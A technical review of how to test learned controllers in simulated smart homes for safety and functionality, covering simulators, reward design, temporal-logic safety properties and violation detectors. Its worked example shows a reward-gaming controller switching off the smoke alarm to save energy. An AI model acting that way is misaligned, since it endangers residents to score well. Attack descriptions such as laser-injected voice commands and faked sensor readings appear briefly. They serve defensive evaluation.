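# Evaluating the Safety and Functionality of Learned Controllers in Simulated Smart Homes

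## The simulated home, its controller and the two things to measure

A smart home is a dwelling in which networked devices measure conditions and operate equipment such as locks, heating, lights, alarms and appliances. Software decides when each device acts, traditionally by following rules that a person wrote. A learned controller instead chooses actions using a policy acquired from data or from trial and error, and nobody can predict everything it will do. Ordinary households now use such programs. Google replaced its older voice assistant with Gemini for Home, which runs on a language model, in October 2025, according to T3's *This Google Home update just made Gemini more reliable*. A year later, Alexander (2026), in *From easier entry to smarter savings, here’s what’s new in Google Home*, announced keyless entry and faster Gemini performance in the same update, so one platform now includes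 both the language model and access to the front door.

Anyone testing a learned controller needs to measure its safety and its functionality. Safety is whether the home stays within its safety properties, which are checkable statements of what must always or never happen there. Functionality is how well the controller does what residents want: complete tasks, maintain comfort, and save energy and money. Mudgerikar's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *Building the Intelligent IOT-EDGE*, analysed the balance between the two. In *Jarvis*, Mudgerikar and Bertino (2020) built a controller meant to deliver both. Testers usually measure safety and functionality with a testbed, which consists of a simulated home, its test situations, a program that detects violations of the safety properties, and a scoring method.

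### The parts of a smart home

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *IoT device* requires a connected device to have at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface. A sensor turns something physical, such as motion or heat, into data, and an actuator turns a command into a physical change, as when a motor slides a bolt. A hub sits between the devices and the software. *Smart Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) describes how each make of lock has its own message format, which the hub converts into common events such as "door locked". Programs subscribe to the events they need and send commands back. Cloud services may store and analyse the data, and residents monitor the home and intervene through a phone or tablet.

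The simplest way to connect sensors to actuators is a trigger-action rule. *Understanding automations*, from the documentation of the open-source home automation platform Home Assistant, divides such a rule into a trigger, an optional condition and an action. For example, when a resident arrives home (trigger) and the sun has set (condition), the rule turns on the living-room lights (action). The trigger is an event, and the condition tests the state of the home when that event occurs. A resident who arrives at four in the afternoon, an hour before sunset, gets no light from this rule, even after the sun sets, because sunset is not the trigger.

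Rules of this kind are easy to inspect, but Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that developers often write them with one device in mind and without regard to the rest of the home. An example is a rule that turns on the heater below a set temperature. If a second rule opens the window when the air is stale, then on a cold evening the heater can end up running with the window open. A learned controller can in principle take the whole home into account, and it may replace the rules or sit on top of them. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes the second arrangement, in which a fixed-command assistant tries each spoken request first and only those it cannot parse go to a language model. Users can also keep the model away from devices they consider critical. Where rules remain, the testbed has to include them, because the rules and the controller jointly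 determine what happens in the home.

### An example home

The following small home is enough to make the main ideas concrete. It has five devices and one fact about the residents.

| Part of the home | Possible states | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Front-door lock | locked, unlocked | 2 |
| Heater | off, low, high | 3 |
| Window | open, closed | 2 |
| Smoke alarm | on, off | 2 |
| Water valve | open, closed | 2 |
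| Occupancy | away, awake, asleep | 3 |

A state is a complete description of the home at one moment, such as door locked, heater low, window closed, alarm on, valve open and residents asleep. Any setting of one device can occur with any setting of the others, so the devices alone have 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 states. With the three values of occupancy, the home has 144. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani use the same product in their formal model, which treats the home as a finite state machine (a list of states with a rule for moving between them).

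The number of states grows quickly as devices are added. A second lock doubles the original 144 states to 288, while ten lamps that are either on or off multiply the 144 by 1,024, to 147,456. Physical quantities count too, so recording the room temperature in whole degrees from 15 to 30 °C multiplies the original 144 by 16. The largest home in *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model controllers, has 135 devices, and if each had only two settings the home would have more than 10^40 states. A program can check all 144 states of the example home in an instant, but checking every state of the larger home is impossible, so testers have to choose which situations to try. Even for the example home, the number of states understates the problem, because order and duration also matter. For example, an alarm that is off for a minute during a battery change passes through the same state as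 one that stays off all night.

### Actions, policies, rewards and episodes

An action is what the controller commands at one time step. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani allow at most one command per device per step, so an action can include commands to several devices. If the example home's controller chooses a setting for each device at every step, where one option is "leave it as it is", it has 48 possible actions in each of 144 states, or 6,912 state-action pairs. After the action, the home moves to a new state, which also depends on the residents and the weather. Occupancy changes only when people come, go, wake or fall asleep.

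The policy maps what the controller observes, which is usually less than the full state, to what it does. In *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a simulator built for language-model controllers, the controller must query devices and rooms through an interface and has no direct access to the rest of the state. A real home is also only partly observable. A motion sensor may detect no movement both when a resident is asleep and when the resident is out, although the right heater setting differs.

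After each step, the controller receives a reward, a number that grades the result. In *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021) gave their simulated smart home a reward of −1 every time the resident changed the temperature or humidity, reasoning that a well-set room needs no correction. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani describe a richer form, the utility a resident gains minus any discomfort and delay.

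A scenario is a starting state of the home plus the events, requests and conditions that follow. An episode is one run of a controller through a scenario, from start to reset. Its length in steps is the total time divided by the interval between decisions, so an hour-long episode with a decision every minute has 60 steps.

### How a learned controller comes to choose its actions

A reinforcement-learning controller starts with no useful policy and acquires one by acting and collecting rewards. In Q-learning, the method in Suman and colleagues' smart home, the controller keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The estimate stands for the total reward to expect after taking that action and acting well from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it corrects the estimate:

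Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and the controller turns the heater off while the resident is awake. The resident turns it back on, the reward is −1, and the estimate for that choice falls to −0.5. If the same thing happens again and the best estimate in the next state is still 0, the estimate falls to −0.75, and the alternatives begin to look better. To discover alternatives, the controller takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one with the highest estimate, and ε shrinks during training. The example home needs a table of 6,912 estimates. For larger homes, a neural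 network computes the estimates instead, which is the deep Q-learning that Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani describe.

A language-model controller is trained before it is installed in a home, mostly on text unrelated to that home. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) explains that the model receives text and predicts the next words, and that developers add access to other services on top. In Home Assistant's developer documentation, the hub sends the model the resident's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model outputs either a reply to the resident or a structured call to one of the tools. The hub carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model generates again. The sample code allows ten such rounds. If the resident says "it's cold in here", the model might read the heater's setting in the first round,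 switch the heater to low in the second and produce the spoken answer in the third. The model can reach only the devices that the user has made available to the assistant, and its standard tools include no administrative tasks.

The residents' wishes reach the model as text in the request, the instructions or a stored record of preferences, and no reward enters the loop. The controller's policy therefore depends on the model, the instructions and the tool descriptions, and changing any of them creates a new policy that needs its own test.

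### Why one score is not enough

On a winter night in the example home, the resident returns at six to a locked door, a closed window, a heater that is off, a smoke alarm that is on and a closed water valve. The resident wants the door to open, the water to run and the room to be warm until bedtime at eleven, and gets up at seven the next morning. In this example, the heater draws 1 kilowatt on low, the alarm draws 5 watts, and the lock and valve draw almost no power. Two safety properties apply, both from examples in Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani. The front door must be locked whenever everyone is out or asleep, and the fire alarm must always be on. Three controllers might run the home over these thirteen hours as follows.

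| Controller | Energy used (kWh) | Violations | Wishes met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for saving energy | 0 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Does nothing | 0.065 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Serves the resident | 5.065 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

With the heater already off, the smoke alarm is the only device still drawing power, so the energy-saving controller can improve its score only by switching the alarm off. In doing so, it follows the best available policy for the reward it was given. On energy alone, it ranks first and the only useful controller ranks last. Counting violations alone is no better, because the useful controller then ties with the one that leaves its resident outside a locked door.

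Combining everything into a single score with penalties is an imperfect fix, because a small change in the penalty, which somebody has to guess, can reverse the controller's behaviour. Suppose a controller loses one point for each kilowatt-hour it uses and a fixed penalty for each waking hour the room is cold. If keeping the room warm uses 1 kWh an hour, the best policy leaves the heater off all evening when the penalty is 0.9 points, but runs it for all five hours when the penalty is 1.1. *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies* (Sanchez and Cai, 2025) reports this difficulty in building control, where performance is very sensitive to the size of the penalty for comfort violations. A single score also hides how much of it came from energy use and how much from violations. If each violation loses five points, a controller that saves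 10 kWh and commits one violation ties with a controller that saves 5 kWh and commits none.

Bui, Das and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications*, describe an alternative that keeps the quantities separate. The controller maximises its expected reward subject to separate limits on one or more unsafe outcomes, such as hours with the alarm off. In the basic version, the limit applies to the expected total, so a limit above zero can allow a rare long outage if most nights have none. In a stricter version, it applies at every step. These are training methods, but the same separation suits evaluation. Reporting the results in two columns takes no extra work, and the tester doesn't have to decide how many kilowatt-hours a working smoke alarm is worth.

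The functionality column should not simply repeat the training reward either. Suman and colleagues placed their controller, which loses a point for every correction, in a home with simulated residents. Some of those residents began to switch activities more often and took longer to adjust the temperature. With two residents in the home, some pairings behaved normally and others showed the same disturbance. The residents were reinforcement-learning models, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it would happen in real households. That is still reason enough to measure the resident's comfort directly as well as the number of corrections. Side effects should be measured too. *SMH-Bench* counts a control task as successful only if the requested devices reach their target settings and the irrelevant devices keep their existing ones.

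### Why testing starts in simulation

Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, warn that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that constraints are met and can therefore act unsafely. In the example home, the winter night has 780 steps at one decision a minute. A controller that explores with ε at 0.1 takes about 78 of them at random. Half of the 48 actions set the alarm to off, so it would disable the alarm by chance about 39 times that night. A language-model controller does not explore this way, but a single mistaken tool call can also leave the home unprotected.

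Real trials are also slow, since a thousand training nights in a real house take nearly three years. Seo and colleagues say they built a simulator because real experiments are costly, impractical to repeat across many configurations, and delayed by waiting for scheduled operations. Their simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second and can run faster than real time, and the same starting state and actions always lead to the same outcome. This repeatability matters as much as the speed, because two controllers can face an identical night and a tester who finds a violation can replay it. In an occupied house, the weather and the residents will have changed by the next attempt. Some scenarios would also be unacceptable to stage in reality, such as starting a kitchen fire in an occupied home to learn whether the controller has left the alarm on.

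A simulated home, however, contains only the hazards that its builders modelled. The example home records whether the smoke alarm is on or off but not its battery level, so running more episodes would never reveal that a controller ignores a dying battery.

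## Choosing a simulator and checking what it can show

Different kinds of home simulator leave out different things, such as the battery level of a smoke alarm. Some track only device settings, while others calculate the heat flowing through every wall but don't model the lock on the front door. A tester therefore has to choose a simulator with particular hazards in mind, and will often need two.

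### Models made only of device states

The example home, with its 144 states, is the simplest kind of testbed. In 96 of those states, at least one of the two safety properties is false, because the door is unlocked while everyone is out or asleep, the alarm is off, or both. If the controller always takes the same action in the same state, a program can apply that action in every state, combine it with each of the three values occupancy might take next, and check all 432 transitions. This proves whether the controller is safe in the model of the home, which sample episodes can't do, however many are run. This check doesn't work for a controller whose action in a given state varies from run to run, as a language model's often does, unless the program follows every action the controller might take.

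*TAESim* (Ban, Ding and colleagues) describes two tools, Soteria and IotSan, that apply model checking to home automation apps. Both find conflicts in which one app triggers another through software, as when one turns on a light at sunset and another unlocks the door whenever that light is on. They miss physical interactions, such as a heater warming the air until another app opens the window. A pure state model also doesn't track elapsed time, so it can't distinguish a door that locks in two seconds from one that takes two hours.

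This abstract treatment often suits security questions. In *Graph-Based Simulation for Cyber-Physical Attacks on Smart Buildings*, Agarwal, Meng and colleagues represent a home as a graph whose nodes are rooms and devices and whose edges are doorways, network links and the placement of devices in rooms. Their program, SHSim, lists every route from an attacker outside to a target and keeps those that a known attack makes passable. In a home with two bedrooms and a living room, it found 9 attack paths when a camera watched the main bedroom and 12 when nothing did, because the attacker could then break in through the window. Another path used a laser to inject a voice command into a smart speaker, which unlocked the front door. The results show which routes exist but give little indication of how likely anyone is to take them, since the user sets the difficulty of each attack. Agarwal, Meng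 and colleagues call for experiments in a real home.

HomeEnv, the simulator inside *SMH-Bench*, applies the same idea to much larger homes. Each device has attributes, such as power or target temperature, and services, which are the operations it accepts. HomeEnv applies a controller's command only if the operation exists for that device and its parameters have the right type and range. Otherwise, it rejects the command and leaves the home unchanged. The small homes average 5.5 rooms and 5.5 devices, the medium ones 10.5 rooms and 35 devices, and the 135-device home has 31 nested rooms. Homes with so many devices are a demanding test of whether a controller can pick the right one. However, in the formal definition, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, with no term for elapsed time or weather. HomeEnv can therefore confirm that a heater's target is 21 °C, but not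 that the bedroom reaches that temperature.

### Virtual devices on a real automation platform

A tester can also keep the real automation software and replace only the hardware. On openHAB, an open-source platform that runs on a computer in the home, a virtual lock is a software item that accepts commands and reports a state. The platform's rule engine handles the lock's events, so this kind of testbed can reveal faults that a simplified model leaves out, such as two rules reacting to one event in an unexpected order. The tester has to script any physical effects, because switching on a virtual heater does not otherwise change the reading on a virtual thermometer. The platform's timers normally follow the computer's clock, so a thirteen-hour night takes thirteen hours to simulate.

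Testbeds that run on a company's servers have further limits. Ban and colleagues list three for the simulator of SmartThings, Samsung's home platform. New products were often unavailable, researchers had to modify each app before a run to collect information from it, and all the work depended on Samsung's server continuing to allow the data exchange.

### Simulators with physics and a clock

Seo and colleagues' simulator, SimuHome, gives each room four environmental variables: temperature, humidity, illuminance (the amount of light) and air quality, measured as PM10, the concentration of airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. It runs in steps, or ticks, of a tenth of a second, so the example winter night takes 468,000 ticks. At each tick, the simulator first advances devices with timed cycles, such as washing machines, then updates the environmental variables, and finally carries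 out any scheduled commands that are due.

For temperature, humidity and PM10, the update has two parts. The simulator adds up the effects of all active devices in the room, and then pulls the result towards a baseline, the value at which the room settles when no device is acting on it:

x̃ = x + Σ Δxᵢ

x_new = x̃ + α Δt (b − x̃)

Here x is the current value, Δxᵢ is the effect of device i during the tick, b is the baseline, Δt is 0.1 seconds and α sets how fast x returns to the baseline. Because the effects add, two air conditioners cool a room faster than one. The default α is 0.0002 for temperature, 0.01 for humidity and 0.1 for PM10. With all devices off, the gap to the baseline therefore halves in about 58 minutes for temperature, 69 seconds for humidity and 7 seconds for particles. The simulator recomputes light at every tick, without using its previous value, as the room's baseline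 plus up to 500 lux from each lamp. A dimmable lamp at level 127 of 254 therefore contributes 250 lux.

These transitions are deterministic, so the episodes are repeatable. The 17 device types follow the command structure of Matter, an industry standard for smart-home devices, including its rules about order. For example, a fan must be on before a controller can set its speed. These rules matter most for scheduled commands. If a controller schedules the fan to run at 40% from ten o'clock, SimuHome confirms the schedule without testing whether the command will work. If the fan is off at ten, the command fails and SimuHome returns no error, so the controller can detect the failure only by checking again. Seo and colleagues chose this behaviour because real platforms can't validate a command in advance either, and it makes SimuHome useful for testing whether a controller verifies its own work.

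SimuHome scores most control tasks by comparing the home's state with the goal when the episode ends or at the scheduled time. The timing of this comparison can change the result. One model's success rate on indirect requests rose from 44% to 62% when the simulator waited three seconds for lights to finish dimming. An end-of-episode comparison can also miss violations, because a controller that switches a device off for ten minutes and then restores it leaves the same final setting as one that never touched it. To count violations, the tester has to record the state throughout the episode.

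TAESim, which Ban and colleagues built in the engineering package MATLAB/Simulink, runs in one-minute steps and focuses on interactions between automation rules. Its room gains heat from the heater and loses it at a rate of (T_in − T_out)/R, where T_in and T_out are the indoor and outdoor temperatures and R is the room's thermal resistance. In one case study, a home's apps had badly chosen thresholds of 27 °C for the heater and 32 °C for the air conditioner. The heater came on at about minute 350, the room reached 32 °C at about minute 440, and the two devices then worked against each other. In another, a robot vacuum set off a motion sensor at night, which changed the home's mode from "sleep" to "occupied". The new mode turned on the heater, and the warm air triggered a rule that opened the window while the residents slept. A state model without temperature would miss the window opening.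 TAESim is also fast, simulating seven days with 5,000 devices in 61 seconds.

### Building-energy simulators

Engineers who design heating systems have far more detailed models than these. EnergyPlus, the most common engine in this work, calculates a building's temperatures and energy use from its geometry, materials, equipment and weather. *Sinergym* (2024) presents an open-source Python testbed that connects such simulations to reinforcement-learning controllers and supplies benchmarks. *CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes BOPTEST as offering standard test cases on detailed building emulators, each with a baseline controller and a fixed set of performance measures. BOPTEST centres on heating, cooling and ventilation.

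CityLearn gives up some of this detail to simulate groups of buildings that share solar panels, batteries and car chargers. According to *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings* (2024), its building models are simplified, and a trained model predicts the indoor temperature from earlier temperatures, loads and weather. It can also simulate power cuts, during which a controller can use only the energy the building has stored or generates.

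The version that Fonseca and colleagues released in September 2026 adds repeatable faults, namely missing meter readings, lost commands and unavailable equipment. It also records the action a controller requested separately from the action the simulator applied. If a controller requests power for a car that is not plugged in, the log shows both the request and an applied power of zero. Safety tests need the same distinction, because a tester should know that a controller sent a command to unlock the door at midnight, even if the command was lost and no violation occurred.

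The length of the time step limits what any of these simulators can show. Fonseca and colleagues use a synthetic trace to show that averaging over longer intervals can hide short peaks in power without changing the annual energy total. A 3-kilowatt kettle that boils for five minutes looks like a steady 0.25 kilowatts in hourly data. Similarly, a simulator that records the home every half hour can miss an alarm that was off for twenty minutes.

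### Recorded households and scale models

Residents' behavior is harder to simulate than the building itself, so some testers use recordings of real residents. A replay testbed runs a new controller on logged days, using records of when people came and went, which appliances they used, and the weather. *CityLearn v2* (2024) takes a related approach, building its virtual communities from a large dataset of energy use in US buildings. Replay works well for weather because the controller doesn't affect it.

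However, residents react to the controller, and the log contains only their reactions to the old one. Suppose the old controller kept the living room at 21 °C and nobody touched the thermostat all evening. If a new controller lets the room fall to 16 °C to save energy, the thermostat in the replay still stays untouched. Under the reward that Suman and colleagues used, which subtracts a point for each correction, the new controller gets a perfect score even though the room is cold. Replay can also make a good controller look worse than it is. If the recorded resident opened a window at eight because the room was stuffy, the window opens at eight in every run, even if the new controller has already aired the room.

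The same flaw distorts safety results. If the old controller always locked the door at night, the log contains no manual locking, so a new controller that sometimes fails to lock the door looks worse than it would with residents who check it. *CityLearn v2* includes occupant feedback that responds during the run. This replaces recorded behavior with a model of the resident, which needs checking like any other part of the simulator.

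The main attraction of a scale model is that real air moves through it, so nobody has to write equations for how warm air moves from one room to the next. In *Interaction and Behaviour Evaluation for Smart Homes*, Mendula, Khodadadeh and colleagues used ScaledHome, a miniature house with six rooms, eight windows and seven doors. A lamp stands for the sun, a large fan for the wind and a small fan for the air conditioning, and motors open the doors and windows.

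A miniature house does not behave like a full-sized one. Its "outdoor" temperature could range only from 21 to 39 °C, so the researchers rescaled weather data from Milan to fit. If the temperature in Milan varied by 9 °C in a day, rescaling would stretch that to 18 °C, doubling every change. Frost can't occur, so the house can't be used to test whether a controller keeps pipes from freezing.

### Checking the simulator against a list of hazards

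Before running any controller, the tester should list each hazard of interest and what the simulator must contain to represent it. The simulator needs both a variable for the hazard and something that changes that variable. TAESim, for example, has a value for smoke, but Ban and colleagues wrote equations only for temperature and left smoke at its default. The table applies this check to two simulators as described in their papers.

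| Hazard | What it requires | SimuHome | TAESim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom too cold overnight | Room temperature, weather, heat loss | Temperature, with a fixed baseline instead of weather | All three |
| Window opens while residents sleep | Window, occupancy | Blinds only, no occupancy | Both |
| Fire while the smoke alarm is off | Smoke, a source of it, an alarm, residents who respond | Only a general particle reading | A smoke value that stays at its default |
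| A command fails unnoticed | Commands or devices that can fail | Scheduled commands | Random device shutdowns |

Some gaps in SimuHome are easy to fill. Seo and colleagues explain how to add a window, modeled as a device that lets in outside heat, and a breaker that trips when the total power load gets too high. SimuHome also leaves out Matter's transport security and the process of joining devices to the network, which are outside its purpose, so it is unsuitable for testing attacks on either.

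For the third hazard in the table, a missing variable can reverse the result. The energy-saving controller from the winter night switched off the smoke alarm. In a simulator that has an alarm but neither smoke nor carbon monoxide, every room temperature is the same with the alarm on or off, and no simulated resident is ever harmed. The only recorded difference is the 0.065 kWh saved, so disabling the alarm looks like a small improvement. SimuHome as supplied also lacks an alarm, so the count of alarm violations is zero for every controller and can't show which ones would switch an alarm off.

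Adding an alarm and a safety property that it must always be on solves part of the problem, because the tester can then count the minutes it was off without simulating smoke or gas. To show the resulting harm, the simulator must also model the gas. Suppose a faulty boiler adds 10 parts per million of carbon monoxide to the air each minute and the alarm sounds at 100 (both figures are invented for the example). If the window is closed, a working alarm wakes the residents after ten minutes, but if the alarm is off, they are still asleep when the level reaches 600 after an hour.

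Now suppose an open window removes a fifth of the gas each minute, so the level never rises above 50. A controller that shuts the window to save heat makes the fault far more dangerous without changing the alarm, and a testbed that checks only the alarm's setting would not detect this.

### Comparing simulated and measured homes

Once the simulator contains the right variables, the tester needs to check how closely they match a real home. The direct method is to run the simulator with the weather, occupancy and device commands recorded in a real house, then compare the simulated temperatures with the measured ones. Replaying the log is valid here because the recorded residents were reacting to the same commands that the simulator receives.

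The comparison should last as long as the episodes in the test. Mendula and colleagues trained several programs to predict the readings in their miniature house, and the best was within 1 °C for about 95% of single predictions. When they fed its predictions back in as the next inputs, it followed the real bedroom temperature for about 6,000 seconds and then drifted away, whereas the example night lasts 46,800 seconds. The thermometers in the miniature house were accurate only to within 1 or 2 °C, so a 1 °C difference between a prediction and a reading could come from the sensor as easily as from the predictor.

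Evidence from real homes is scarce, but a recent trial tested a simulation-trained controller in an occupied house. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) built an EnergyPlus model of a three-storey house in Madrid, trained a controller in it through Sinergym, and installed the controller in the real house without further training. The controller set the heating-water temperature and valve positions every half hour. In the simulated winter, the worst problem was a bedroom that fell up to 2 °C below its comfort range. In the real house, between 24 March and 5 April 2026, the reported violations were brief peaks less than 1 °C above the range in a bathroom and dressing area.

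The simulated cold spells and the Madrid spring were different tests, so the smaller figure does not mean that the real house was easier to control or that the model was pessimistic. In the trial, sunlight kept warming some rooms after the controller had closed their heating valves, and Manjavacas and colleagues identify these solar gains as a main source of mismatch between the model and the house.

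The simulated residents also differed from the real ones. During training, each zone had a 5% chance of a new temperature setting at every half-hour step, an average of 2.4 changes a day. The family in Madrid kept its comfort ranges constant for most of the trial. The controller was therefore trained on more frequent changes than it faced in the home, which is safer than the reverse. A trial of under two weeks can't show how it would handle a household that behaves differently from both the simulated residents and this family.

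Some mismatch will remain, and the tester can vary whatever is uncertain to see how much it matters. Before the Madrid trial, Manjavacas and colleagues took a controller trained in a simulated house in Stockholm and tested it in versions with leakier walls, different windows and different materials. The average comfort violation stayed near 0.1 °C in most versions but reached about 0.5 °C in the worst, and energy use rose in every one. For a safety test, the uncertain quantities might be how fast smoke spreads, how long a lock takes to respond or how often residents override the controller. If one controller beats another at some plausible settings and loses at others, the tester has to measure the real value of the quantity that changes the ranking, because running more episodes at the default setting won't show which controller is better.

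## Deciding what counts as a safety violation

A simulator records what every device did during an episode, and the tester has to decide which parts of that record are violations. Residents usually express their worries loosely, as in "I don't want anyone walking in while we're asleep". A violation checker can't test for that until the tester decides which doors matter, how to tell that everyone is asleep, and whether a door that locks two minutes after bedtime is acceptable.

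In *IOTGUARD*, Celik, Tan and McDaniel start from the things people value, such as a door lock. For each one, they write down what it should do in normal use (unlock when a resident arrives) and what limits apply (open only when an authorised person asks). The limits become safety properties. In the example home, the worry about intruders becomes the property that the front door is locked whenever everyone is out or asleep. The simulator tracks both variables in this property.

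### Four forms of safety property

| Form | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The window is never open while the heater is on | G not (window open and heater on) |
| Forbidden action in a context | The controller never unlocks the door while the residents are asleep | G (asleep → no unlock command) |
| Required action that never came | Once the residents are asleep, the door locks before they wake | G (asleep → (asleep U locked)) |
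| Missed deadline | Once the residents are asleep, the door is locked within two minutes | G (asleep → (locked or X locked or XX locked)) |

The notation is linear temporal logic, which Pradeep, Pal and Kant use for such properties in *Automating Conflict Detection and Mitigation in Large-Scale IoT Systems*. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The expression p U q means that q eventually becomes true and p stays true until then. The table assumes one step per minute.

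Suppose the residents fall asleep at eleven with the door unlocked, and the controller does nothing all night. A tester who checks only for forbidden actions finds no violation, because the controller never sends an unlock command. A property that requires a lock command after the residents fall asleep would catch the failure. If the controller instead locks the door at three in the morning, that property holds, and only a check with a deadline detects that the door was unlocked for four hours. Kang, Sim and Lo point out in *IoTBox* that an attacker can also leave the house open without any new command, by disabling the automation that locks the door at bedtime.

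Deadlines are awkward to express in this logic because it counts steps rather than measuring time. In SimuHome, where a step lasts a tenth of a second, "within two minutes" covers 1,200 steps. Pradeep and colleagues divide time into slots of several lengths, so that a property can refer to the next slot. *PatrIoT*, by Yahyazadeh, Hussain and colleagues, attaches a time window to each operator and expresses properties in terms of past events. The deadline then becomes a requirement that if the residents have been asleep for the past two minutes, the door was locked at some moment during that time. A checker can decide this immediately from the log, but it has to wait to decide a forward-looking property. If the episode ends during the wait, the result is undecided, so a test of overnight locking should run until the residents wake.

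### Accidents and security breaches

A controller error and an attacker can both leave a door unlocked. But many breaches don't show up in the device states, because an unlocked door looks the same whether a resident or a stranger sent the command. A safety property that detects these breaches has to include the sender: G (unlock command → authorised sender). The testbed must therefore log where each command came from.

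Celik and colleagues wrote two properties of this kind for IoTGuard, their safety layer for home automation apps. An event that anyone can cause must not change a device that only the residents should control, and private information must not reach a public place. They tested 30 official rules from IFTTT, a service that connects devices to online accounts. One turned on a light whenever anybody tweeted #ChristmasSpirit, which is harmless, but one of the deliberately flawed rules in their other experiment unlocked the door when anybody checked in online with a certain hashtag.

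An authorised sender can also act on false information. For example, a malicious app can fake a high temperature reading so that a legitimate app opens the window. *Towards Practical Integrity in the Smart Home with HomeEndorser* (2021) describes a defence that checks commands from third parties before they run. Before accepting a claim that the residents are home, it checks whether other devices, such as the door lock and the motion detector, support the claim. In a simulated home, the checker can compare the claim with the true occupancy.

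Whether an action is a safety violation can depend on earlier events. Yahyazadeh and colleagues describe a building where people need a card to enter a room but can leave freely, so an intruder who climbs through a window can open the door from inside. Their property allows the door to unlatch from inside only if accepted cards outnumber earlier unlatchings. This stops the intruder, but it would also trap the second of two people who entered on one card.

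Testers should count accidents and breaches separately because their frequencies mean different things. A mistake that occurs in one episode in a thousand may be rare in practice, but an attacker who finds the conditions that caused it can recreate them repeatedly.

### Lists written by hand

Soteria, IoTGuard and IoTCOM all rely on lists of properties that researchers wrote. Soteria checks its properties before any app runs. IoTGuard extends that list and enforces it while the home is running. Of its 36 properties, 30 concern particular devices, four concern how programs interact, and two cover the information breaches above. IoTCOM builds a formal model of all the apps in a home and checks their joint behaviour, also against 36 properties.

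A ready-made list is a useful start because it includes hazards that a tester might forget. One entry in IoTGuard's list forbids disabling the alarm or restricting its use to save energy, as the energy-saving controller did on the winter night. Another requires an alarm when the main door stays open too long.

General lists also flag behaviour that residents want. A vacation-lighting app switches lights on and off in an empty house so that burglars think somebody is home. IoTGuard's list requires lights to be off when the user is away, so the app breaks this rule whenever it turns a light on. Kang and colleagues tested 500 randomly chosen apps, one at a time, against IoTCOM's list and found 572 violations in total, with 326 apps (65%) breaking at least one property.

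Kang and colleagues argue that many of these are false alarms, because a person who installs a single app probably understands what it does. That assumption is generous, and they discuss only four cases in detail. In one, an app switches lights off after a suspected burglar has left, which violates a property that lights stay on while somebody is home. The 65% measures how often ordinary apps conflict with a general list of properties, but not how often the list is wrong.

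A tester can allow intended behavior by adding an exception to a safety property. PatrIoT's language has an "except" clause for this, so a property can forbid turning on a light in an empty house except when the residents have enabled vacation lighting. Exempting the whole app would be too broad. In an example from Celik and colleagues, a similar app turns on a light, a second app responds by setting the home's mode to "home", and a third responds to the new mode by turning on the heater and unlocking the patio door. The exception should cover only the light, because the unlocked door is a real violation.

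### Properties mined from one home

IoTBox records what a particular home already does and forbids everything else, rather than using general lists. It starts from IoTCOM's model, in which each app is a set of trigger-action rules. For each action, such as unlocking the door, IoTBox finds every chain of events that can cause it.

Kang and colleagues illustrate this with three apps. One sets the home's mode to "home" when a sensor detects motion, another does so when somebody switches on a light, and the third unlocks the door when the mode changes or when a resident taps a button. IoTBox first proposes that the door never unlocks unless the mode has changed to "home":

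¬unlock W home-mode

Here ¬ means "not" and W is a weaker form of U: the door stays locked until the mode changes, which may never happen. A model checker, a program that searches all behaviours of the model, looks for a counterexample. It might find the button. IoTBox adds the button to the permitted causes and asks again:

¬unlock W (home-mode or button)

The search continues until no counterexample remains. IoTBox then traces every loop-free path from each cause to the action, such as motion → "home" mode → unlock.

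While the home runs, IoTBox checks recent events against each action's paths, and an action should occur when one of its paths is complete. If the door unlocks without a completed path, the action is disallowed. If a path is complete and the door stays locked, the action is missing. Every trigger in a path must appear in the recent events, but IoTBox rejects a path on its conditions only if there is evidence that one is false, because a condition may depend on an event older than those it keeps, such as a mode change days ago.

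To test it, Kang and colleagues built 20 altered sets of apps. In 15 the alteration added malicious or faulty behaviour, and in five it removed behaviour that the home needed. They measured precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of altered sets that raise an alarm:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed alterations)

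| Method | Added behaviour caught (of 15) | Missing behaviour caught (of 5) | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject any action never seen before | 8 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| DSM | 13 | 0 | 3 | 81% | 65% |
| IoTBox | 12 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

DSM is an earlier method that uses a neural network to learn normal sequences of events. Its percentages in the table are calculated from the individual results Kang and colleagues list, but their printed summary gives 75% and 70%. On added behaviour alone, DSM caught one more case than IoTBox but raised three false alarms. IoTBox has higher recall only because it detects missing actions.

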